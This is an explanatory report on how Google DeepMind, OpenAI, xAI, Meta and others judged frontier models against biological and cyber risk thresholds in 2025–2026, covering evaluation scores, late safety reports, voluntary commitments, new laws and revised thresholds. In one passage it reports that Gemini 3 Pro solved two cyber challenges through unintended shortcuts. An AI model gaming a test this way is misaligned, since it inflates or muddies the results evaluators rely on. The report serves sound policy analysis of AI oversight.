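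Anthropic acted on its own warning by speeding up work on classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. It used them to strengthen its ASL-2 protections before the policy required it to. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, which Anthropic published on 19 March 2025, described "early warning" signs of rapid progress, with models approaching or exceeding expert knowledge in some areas of biology, but maintained that they fell short of Anthropic's thresholds. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule the capability out.

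## How could Gemini 2.5 Pro pass Google's cyber alert level and still count as below the threshold?

Google DeepMind's policy, unlike Anthropic's, had a category for models just below a threshold. A model that passed an alert threshold stayed in that category until the company judged whether it had also reached the higher Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first released in March 2025, had passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift. The company judged that the model was still below the critical level and continued to release new versions.

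### What an alert was meant to do

Google DeepMind designed its alert thresholds mainly to learn about models it had not yet tested. It assumed that capabilities rise by a limited amount between rounds of testing, so it can set the alert below the critical level by the largest amount they can rise before the next round. A model below the alert can then improve by that amount without passing the critical level, and the company can wait until the next round to test its successors.

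Google twice relied on earlier test results when it assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. When it updated the model in May, it repeated some of the cyber tests but none of the biological ones, because the March version had not set off the biological alert.

The reasoning no longer holds once a model passes the alert. The model might be anywhere between the alert and the critical level, or already past both, and its successor might reach the critical level before anyone tests it. The company needs separate evidence to conclude that the model is still below the critical level.

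Version 2.0 of the framework, which was in force at the time, required Google DeepMind to follow an alert with an assessment of the model, involving outside experts "as needed", and a response plan. The company expected most plans to focus on protecting the model's weights and preventing misuse. If the model was still "quite distant" from the threshold, the plan might only add more tests. The company set no deadline for any of these steps.

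For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google announced more frequent cyber tests and faster work on safeguards, but did not describe the safeguards. It also did not publish an estimate of how close the model was to the threshold, and said only that revisions "in the next few months" could reach it.

### The cyber scores

Google DeepMind used two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The older set combined a public collection of easy challenges, the company's own medium set, and a hard set from the training platform Hack the Box. The newer "key skills" benchmark had 48 challenges from an outside vendor, covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden during and after an attack. The company rated easy challenges at the level of a college student, medium ones at a graduate student's level, and hard ones at an experienced cybersecurity professional's.

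The March and May scores below come from the 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The original card, published on 16 April, had no dangerous-capability results. The June scores come from the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Older set: easy | Older set: medium | Older set: hard | Key skills: easy | Key skills: medium | Key skills: hard |
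|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| May 2025 | – | – | – | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| June 2025 | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticized all three companies' verdicts, said Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges. That is correct for the March and May versions, but the June version solved 6.

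Google DeepMind had to rule out two cyber levels. For cyber autonomy, which concerned cheap or fully automated attacks on weakly defended organisations, it argued that the June version could not consistently complete roughly half of the medium and hard challenges. The weakness of this argument is that an attack on a poorly defended organisation may not require professional-level skill, and the model solved 11 of the 13 medium challenges in the older set. In the argument's favour, each challenge is a separate exercise, while a complete attack requires many steps in sequence.

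Google noted that a model could fail the older set of challenges and still speed up a human attacker in phases of an attack they didn't cover, so the older set could not rule out cyber uplift. Google relied instead on the key skills benchmark, reasoning that automating these skills even partially could reduce the resources an attacker needs.

In May, Google DeepMind said the model was below the uplift level because it "still struggles with most of our hard challenges", which the company called representative of real-world scenarios. By the time of the technical report, the model had solved half of them, and the company had changed "most" to "many". The company also wrote that the model showed "surprisingly high aptitude" on these challenges. Both descriptions fit the scores, but the ease of the rewording shows that the company's reason did not depend on any fixed score.

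A better argument for the verdict, which Google DeepMind did not spell out, is that the uplift level required a model to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten. Suppose a model does a share s of the work at no cost and leaves the rest unchanged. The attack then costs 1 − s of what it did before, so a tenfold reduction requires s to be at least 0.9. A model that did half the work would only halve the cost. On this reasoning, a model could solve half the hard challenges and still be well short of the level.

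But a model that solves half the challenges could remove much more than half of an attack's cost, if the skills it has are the expensive ones. Google published no way to convert the share of challenges solved into the share of cost removed.

### Good tests, but no decision rule

Stein-Perlman thought the cyber tests seemed good and the scores were low enough to suggest the model lacked dangerous capabilities. But he complained that Google DeepMind hadn't shown this. It did not state its thresholds, compare the scores with those of human testers, or explain what result would change its mind.

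He also doubted that the company had got the best performance out of the model. The May card didn't give the number of attempts per cyber challenge or describe the model's tools, except that it had no internet access. He expected that better software around the model would already raise its scores considerably.

The technical report partly answered him. The model could run commands and Python scripts, and the software prompted it to think about its plans and adjust them. It had between 30 and 50 attempts at each key skills challenge, and a single success counted as solving it. A model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92. Google DeepMind is therefore unlikely to have underestimated the model much by giving it too few attempts.

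Google may still have missed some of the model's abilities because it tested the model with basic software, which it described as a "simple harness". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done far better on simulated networks when its harness handled the details of an attack. Part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over earlier Gemini models may also come from having more attempts, since the earlier models had only 10 to 30 at each key skills challenge.

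Stein-Perlman gave an example of how much such choices can matter. Google DeepMind first reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.15 on a set of AI research tasks. It later recalculated the score by METR's method, which gives credit for several attempts, and reported 0.73 in the May card. The cyber scores already counted the best of many attempts, so the same correction would not have raised them.

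Readers can check how many challenges the model solved at each level of difficulty, and whether the company's description matches. They can also run the medium set from the older tests, because Google DeepMind made it public. They cannot check where the alert threshold was. It must have been no higher than the March results, but the 2025 documents put no upper limit on the score that would count as reaching the critical level. So a reader could confirm that the model had improved and that the company had acknowledged this, but not tell how much further the model had to go.

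### The biological verdict

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach its biological alert level. This was a stronger claim than saying the model was below the critical level, because it implied that models built before the next round of tests would also be below the critical level.

The only scores behind this claim came from six sets of multiple-choice questions. One was an early version of SecureBio's virology test, three came from LAB-Bench, including ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, and two were the biology and chemistry sections of a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Google shuffled the answer options and ran each set 100 times, so position and chance had little effect on the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than every previous Gemini model on all six.

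The company reasoned that these questions covered information necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that could not answer them was less likely to be dangerous. This reasoning is only reassuring if the model scores low. Google DeepMind did not say what counted as a low score or give human scores for comparison, although some were available, including one for ProtocolQA. Stein-Perlman believed the model outperformed human experts on at least some of the six sets.

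The verdict therefore depended on open-ended questions. Specialists asked the model about steps in a range of biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, and judged whether its answers were accurate, complete and usable. The questions ranged from ones a beginner might ask to ones that required a PhD and years of experience. The model often gave detailed and accurate answers, and some were "technically precise and potentially actionable". But it did not "consistently or completely" help the user through all the key bottlenecks, and Google concluded that the model was below the level.

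This conclusion applies a stricter standard than the alert level, which required only that a model "significantly assist" an attacker. A model can do that without being consistent or complete. Google DeepMind could reply that a weapons project fails if any essential step fails, so a model that leaves a bottleneck in place may add little to anyone's real ability. That reply is persuasive if nobody could get past the remaining bottleneck by other means, such as a paper, a knowledgeable acquaintance or another attempt with the same model. The company didn't say how many bottlenecks the model had failed to overcome, or how often it had succeeded with the others.

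Google DeepMind also argued that Gemini 2.0 could already provide many of the model's answers. That argument has little bearing on the verdict, because the framework's baseline was an attacker without generative AI. The relevant comparison was with internet search, and the company found that the model offered "incremental uplift" over it.

Google had no open-ended tests of its own for chemical weapons. Outside testers covered chemistry, but the May card's section on these weapons reported only internal results. The only published evidence on chemistry was one set of multiple-choice questions, on which the model had improved.

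Stein-Perlman objected that it was unclear whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. The published results are compatible with either view. Within months, a more powerful version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the biological alert level.

### An alert that stayed on

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges. The company could therefore no longer say, as it had in May, that its model struggled with them. It again reported that its model had passed the cyber alert level but not reached the critical level.

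Some of the rise from 6 to 11 may reflect easier conditions. The model could now search the web, and testers allowed up to 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty of the challenge. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 39% chance of solving a challenge within 50 attempts and an 87% chance within 200. Gemini 3 Pro also found unintended shortcuts in two of the challenges it solved. Google DeepMind's experts thought it could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them to be cautious.

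Google DeepMind now based its verdict on 13 new challenges. The old challenges tested single tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, while the new ones simulated attacks with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the new challenges. The company said it had begun developing the harder set because it expected the old one to become inadequate.

Thirteen failures are fairly good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks reliably. If the challenges are a representative sample, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is about 21%, since 0.79^13 ≈ 0.05. But the results were preliminary, and the company did not report how many stages the model completed before it failed.

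A more serious problem is that these failures are better evidence of limited autonomy than of limited uplift. A human attacker could take over at the stage where the model gets stuck. Google DeepMind had made this point about its older tests, saying they could not rule out uplift because a model might still help people with other parts of an attack. The single-task challenges were closer to what the uplift level described, and Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all of them.

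The company had other evidence that might fill this gap. It had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks from the previous 15 years, and asked one or two experts per attack to estimate the cost of each phase and how much of it AI could automate. Its cybersecurity experts used this work to decide whether the model had reached the level. Outside testers also found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had more difficulty with hard ones. This is the right kind of analysis for a threshold about help to attackers, but Google DeepMind published none of the cost estimates, so readers had only the scores.

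Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the model had greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and had again reached the alert threshold, but was still below the critical level. The card gave no cyber scores, but it did report on the model's "Deep Think" mode, which uses more computing power per answer. The mode performed considerably worse than the model without it once testers took cost into account, and no better even when they allowed it a great deal of computing power. That result addresses the reasonable worry that the mode would make the model more capable, but it doesn't show how far either version was from the critical level.

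By then, Google's newest Pro models had been above the cyber alert for 11 months. This did not violate the framework, since version 2.0 had dropped the original figures for the margin between the alert and the critical level, but the long gap still needs explaining. The alert may have been too cautious, with the critical level much further away than Google DeepMind thought in May 2025. Or the company's standard for reaching that level may have risen as its models improved. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the company never stated in advance what score would mean that a model had reached the level.

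Under Google DeepMind's design, an alert is informative for one testing interval. It means that the next model might cross the critical level, so the company must test that model directly. If that model is below the level, a second alert adds almost nothing, because the margin is already known to be gone. The same alert covered models that solved 4, 6 and 11 of the 12 hard challenges. From Gemini 3 Pro onwards, the useful information was in the direct comparison with the critical level, which was also the part readers could check least.

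The standing alert had no effect on whether Google DeepMind could release a model. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, the company stated that a model below every critical level posed an acceptable level of severe risk for deployment. The section on response plans no longer mentioned a possible hold. Google DeepMind said that it continued to deploy safeguards against cyber misuse, and estimated that those for Gemini 3 Pro substantially reduced the risk.

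One remedy is to add intermediate levels with their own requirements, as Google DeepMind did in April 2026 when it introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" alongside the critical ones. Another is to limit who can use a model while its risks are uncertain. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon that autumn, it initially offered the model only to a select group of trusted cyber defenders, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

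## Which leading models of 2025 were released without a published verdict?

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it published neither a model card nor a verdict. The scores and the cyber alert followed weeks later. Several other leading models of 2025 came out before their developers had published any biological or cyber results. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each published a report late. Meta and Amazon said at launch that they had tested their models, but gave no scores. OpenAI published no biological or cyber results for GPT-4.1, and xAI published none for Grok 3. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba and the French company Mistral seem to have published none for their models either.

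| Model | Released | Report | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February | 25 February, 23 days later | Medium, "on the cusp" of helping novices | Medium |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | First card after 22 days, without these results; results by 9 May | Below the alert threshold | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Card dated 20 August, 42 days later | Above expert baselines; filters added | Below a human professional |
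| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April | At launch | Tests mentioned, no results | A conclusion, but no scores |
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | 30 April | Red-teaming mentioned at launch; results in July | Below Amazon's threshold | Below Amazon's threshold |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card | – | – |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February | None | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January | None known by June | – | – |
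| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 28 April | None known by June | – | – |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May | None known by June | – | – |

### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope" (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The reports should include the safety evaluations conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities where these can be responsibly disclosed, and the results of adversarial testing.

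The commitment to publish reports sets no deadline. The preamble says that companies have a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and that this means testing them and publishing the results. Read strictly, that would require publication before release, but the preamble states principles, and the commitment itself does not repeat this requirement.

A bigger problem is that the commitments cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the signatories probably owed a report on all their models in the table. If it means the day of release, a company owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than any other on the market, and the company itself decides whether it is.

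The second set of promises, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates from May 2024. The original signatories included xAI and Mistral, as well as Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The commitments define frontier models as ones that "match or exceed" the most advanced, so they cover a model that only equals the best. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither document.

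The Seoul signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to check whether it had breached their thresholds and how close it was to doing so. They also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. In paragraph VIII, they agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in the assessments.

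The Seoul text doesn't mention a report for each model or a deadline for publishing one. But companies promised to check particular models against thresholds, and the public can't tell whether a company has done so without information about those models. A company would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that publishing a safety policy was transparent enough.

### Reports that came late

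OpenAI launched deep research for Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025 without publishing a risk rating for the underlying model. The next day it added a note to its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), saying that it had rated the model Medium and would publish a system card when it opened the product to Plus subscribers. It did both on 25 February, so the evidence for the rating appeared more than three weeks after launch.

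The note left out the most important news: deep research was the first model OpenAI had rated Medium in cybersecurity, and the company thought its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. Pro subscribers had been using the product for 23 days before outsiders learned either fact. OpenAI said it had run its Preparedness tests before the launch and used the interval for further testing. That is a sensible way to stage a release but a weaker reason to delay the report, because the White House commitments cover public releases and make no exception for those limited to expensive subscriptions.

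Google took longer to publish its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On 16 April Google released the first model card, but again deferred the dangerous-capability results, this time to a report that was "coming soon". It had published them by 9 May, and the technical report *Gemini 2.5* followed in June.

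Google called its March release "experimental" and tied the technical report to the date when the 2.5 series became generally available. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text has an exception for experimental models. An exception might be reasonable for a small trial, in which few people could misuse the model, but anyone could use Google's experimental version free of charge from 25 March, as the campaign group PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* points out.

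Google also changed the model's label after releasing it. Its April card described "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but in the May card Google DeepMind called that same model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for the newer version. If a company can relabel a model after the fact, the label can't determine when the company owes the public a report.

Google's better defence is that no promise contained a deadline and that it did eventually publish. That probably satisfies the letter of the White House commitment, but it is less convincing for paragraph VIII of the Seoul text. The words "if at all" in that paragraph allow a company to answer that no outsider was involved, but it still has to answer. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, Google's reply did not address the question.

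On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians used this paragraph as the basis for an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". TIME reported that the signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. Google had published its technical report by then, so the complaint was more about a broken precedent than missing information.

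Some readers thought the letter was aimed at the wrong company, since Google was at worst the third-best at publishing such results, and Meta and xAI were much worse. Supporters replied that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer headquartered in Britain, where the signatories had some influence, and that Meta and xAI already had poor reputations for safety. Both points are fair. Parliamentarians paid less attention to the companies that had published the least than to Google, which had published a good deal, though late.

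Academics and policy analysts objected earlier. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market first and look into its safety afterwards. The analogy doesn't quite fit, because Google said it had tested the model before release and was late only in publishing the results. But when a report comes out weeks after the model instead of with it, outsiders have to trust that the company reached its verdict before the release and didn't write it to fit.

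### Grok 4

xAI could not plausibly have called Grok 4 anything less than a frontier model. At the launch, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Musk said it was smarter than almost all graduate students "in all disciplines simultaneously". The company had not signed the White House commitments but had signed the Seoul ones.

Eight days later, xAI had still not published a report. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), the company did not respond when asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would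 seem to call for additional safeguards.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, answered the last question. With its safeguards removed, the model scored between 44% and 47% on BioLP-bench, against 38% for human experts. On SecureBio's virology test it scored 60% in the version for developers and 71% in the consumer version, while expert virologists had scored 22%. xAI used only the questions without images, so the human comparison is not exact, but the gap is very large. In June, Ho and Berg had given the best score known to them on the full test as 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. As far as anyone could tell from published scores, then, a model with some of the strongest biological knowledge available had been on sale for six weeks with no safety report.

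xAI did not argue that the model lacked dangerous biological knowledge. It described biology as its area of highest concern and said it had deployed filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. Its conclusion that Grok 4 presented "a low risk for malicious use" depended on these protections. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* counts xAI with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers that now thought their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The card doesn't say whether the filters were already running on 9 July, which is what an outsider would most want to know about the six weeks without a report.

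For cyber, xAI did give something like a below-threshold verdict. Grok 4 solved 43% of the 40 challenges in CyBench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises. Outside testers, whom the card does not name, found it less capable than a human professional at carrying out complete attacks. xAI concluded that its basic refusal policy, which instructs the model to decline clearly harmful requests, was a sufficient safeguard. xAI did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities, reasoning that governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials.

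### Tests without results

Meta's model card for Llama 4 has a short section on severe risks. It says that Meta ran expert-designed evaluations for biological and chemical risks, but gives no scores or conclusion. For cyber risks, Meta concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes, but again published no scores. Ho and Berg found no detail about the biological tests except that they included red-teaming.

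If Llama 4 was within the scope of the White House commitments, this is difficult to reconcile with them, because they include reporting the *results* of adversarial testing. Llama 4 was probably within scope under the 2023 reading of "current". Under the other reading, Meta could argue that it was outside the scope because better models were already on the market.

In 2024, Meta inferred from low scores on its own cyber test, CyberSecEval 2, that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Google security researchers then let models reason at length and use tools, and the score on one part of the test rose from 5% to 100%. A reader who knows that Meta was satisfied with its tests of Llama 4, but not how it ran them, can't tell whether the company made a similar mistake. A mistake would also be harder to correct than at OpenAI or Google, because Meta released the model's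 weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back or add filters later.

Amazon, another signatory of both documents, mentioned red-teaming its Nova models but gave no results at launch. In July 2025, about ten weeks after releasing Nova Premier, the most capable of the family, it published a separate evaluation and concluded that the model was below the thresholds in Amazon's own policy.

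### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", the company said, according to Fortune. This defence is reasonable under the wording of the promises. OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, and it released o3, with a system card, two days after GPT-4.1. The Seoul definition requires a model to match the most advanced models, which GPT-4.1 did not. The White House commitments covered it only if the frontier stayed where it was in 2023. In its revised framework, published the day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI promised results for major deployments but did not define "major".

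A verdict on a stronger model is also evidence about a weaker one, so if o3 was below High, GPT-4.1 very likely was too. This isn't certain, because a model that is weaker overall may be better at one thing. GPT-4.1 was built for developers and was particularly good at coding. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that it scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a software engineering test. OpenAI had also published reports more broadly than its reason suggests, including full reports on o3-mini and GPT-4.5, which both did worse than earlier models on several tests.

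On 14 May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched a web page with safety scores for its models. The page covered GPT-4.1, but the scores that VentureBeat reports are for refusals, factual accuracy and jailbreaks, not dangerous capabilities. On one academic jailbreak test, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.23, behind o3. OpenAI called the page a "snapshot", according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025), and referred readers to its system cards for more, but GPT-4.1 didn't have one.

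### Half of the developers in Epoch AI's count

In a June 2025 survey for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg reviewed the model releases of eight notable developers. They credited a release with biological tests only if its report gave at least a line or two about methods and results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reported some biological testing. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had done any.

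xAI came closest. A week before it launched Grok 3, it published a draft risk policy saying that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests, which leaves open whether it used them. It promised a revised policy within three months and missed that date. Mistral had promised transparency at Seoul, and its silence is harder to excuse than that of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not. None of the four is known to have given a reason.

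Missing tests don't show that a model was dangerous. Outsiders could in principle have run their own tests, but they seldom made up for the missing ones. Government institutes and research groups tested models less often than developers released them, and they did not name the models in some of their published work. Ho and Berg also pointed out that it was rare to know how one company's model performed on another company's private tests. For example, a reader could not look up how DeepSeek-R1 would have scored in Anthropic's uplift trial.

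### What the law now requires

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept failing to meet voluntary commitments, lawmakers would have to write clear requirements that the companies "can't shirk". Two sets of rules now impose some requirements of this kind.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a report by the time it deploys such a model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

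For a model above the computing limit, these rules close most of the gaps of 2025. A company can't publish its report six weeks late or mention tests without summarising the results. It also can't decide for itself what counts as a frontier model, although outsiders may not know how much computing power it used. A company might still argue that an "experimental" model is exempt, because the law exempts access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate a model. That argument would be hard to make for a model that everyone can use for free. The law lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds.

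The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to evaluate it and reduce the risks. Companies that sign the act's code of practice send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model when they put it on the market, but they need to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore see a verdict that the public does not. Meta refused to sign the code, while xAI signed the safety chapter.

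Some of the models in the table would escape both laws' computing limits. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token of text. DeepSeek-R1 was built on a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, which gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

That is a third of the European limit and a thirtieth of the Californian one. R1's further training would have had to triple the total to reach even the European limit.

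Practice among the companies that had been late began to change before California's law took effect. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, reports that the company ran its tests before release, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated the day the model launched. Public criticism and the European code are both possible reasons. xAI's next policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is dated 31 December, a day before the Californian law required it to have one. The number of cyber tests in its cards also grew, from two in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's new name, to four in the card for Grok 4.6.

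OpenAI now publishes reports on the kind of smaller update it might once have called "not a frontier model". Examples are the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Google released Gemini 3 Pro and its safety report in the same month. But its February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a cyber verdict without any cyber scores, much as Meta had done for Llama 4.

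## Did the thresholds and tests change as models approached them?

All three companies rewrote their policies as their models approached the thresholds, and Anthropic also changed how it scored some of its biological tests. Some of these changes made it easier to judge a model below a threshold, and others made it harder. Several others, including one that critics attacked as a last-minute lowering of standards, changed only what a company must do after a model crosses a threshold.

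OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out the day before o3 and o4-mini, when the company must already have had most of the models' test results. Other revisions were further in time from a model release.

| Date | Policy | Models around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Seven weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Five weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
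| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | One day before o3 and o4-mini |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | About two months before Gemini 3 Pro |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Two weeks after a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro |
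| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 |

### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's new definition of High in biology covers only models that help novices with known threats. The old definition also covered models that enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. Novel threats now appear under Critical, the level above, and only if they are "highly dangerous". OpenAI explained that High was for models that significantly increase existing risks, and Critical for models that create a new kind of risk. As a result, a model that helped an expert develop a less dangerous novel threat would have been High on 14 April but would have reached neither level from 15 April.

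Two other changes made it harder for a model to stay below High. The definition now compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so help that earlier chatbots could already give still counts. OpenAI also stopped rating models a second time with their safeguards on, which it called a flawed approach. A model rated High now keeps that rating regardless of its safeguards, and OpenAI has to show separately that the safeguards are good enough.

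OpenAI's new cyber definition is easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. The old one required "high-value exploits against hardened targets". The new one covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which seems a lower bar. A model that automates whole operations now has to succeed only against "reasonably hardened" targets, but OpenAI no longer mentions giving it a detailed strategy. A model that could follow such a strategy but not devise one might have met the old definition and would fail the new one. This roughly describes o3's performance on OpenAI's simulated networks.

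OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium ratings because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Neither rating had required extra safeguards, so removing them made a below-High verdict no easier to reach, but it did make the verdict less informative. Models as far apart in hacking ability as GPT-4.5 and o3 would now both be "not High". OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of topics for further research, partly because it could not study them fully outside classified settings. The old CBRN verdict had therefore become a verdict on biology and chemistry, with biological tests used to judge both.

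Google DeepMind changed its wording most in September 2025. Version 2.0 had set the biological level at significant help for an attacker with few resources. In version 3.0, the company included attackers with "low to medium" resources and asked whether the model's help would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm rises whenever an attack becomes more likely to succeed, even if the help is unreliable. Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below the biological alert partly because the model did not help "consistently or completely", and that argument is weaker under the new wording. But the company did not say how much additional harm would meet the threshold, or list the scenarios it would use to judge this.

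For cyber risk, version 3.0 removed the requirement that a model cut an attacker's resources by a factor of ten, and replaced the baseline of 2024 AI tools with one that has no generative AI. Both changes should make it harder for a model to stay below the level, but dropping the factor of ten also left the definition without a figure that critics could check. Version 3.0 also dropped the separate level for cyber autonomy, so cheaply automating attacks on weakly defended organisations would now put a model over a threshold only if the harm was severe.

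In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN, defined by a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". A model that reaches it needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not the full safety case required at the critical level. The new level makes it harder to clear a model completely in biology. The company added no such level for cyber, where its newest Pro models had been above the alert threshold for a year.

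Anthropic, by contrast, did not change its definition as its models approached the threshold. It kept the same wording in the May 2025 version, so it judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 by the same definition and reached different decisions.

By July 2026, Anthropic had narrowed this threshold to chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The change had little effect on its leading models, because the company had begun to assume that they were above the threshold. For example, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Claude Opus 5, and described this as "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the threshold on known weapons.

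That left novel weapons as the biological threshold still in dispute, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026. The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about, and ConductAtlas reports that the company called the change a clarification.

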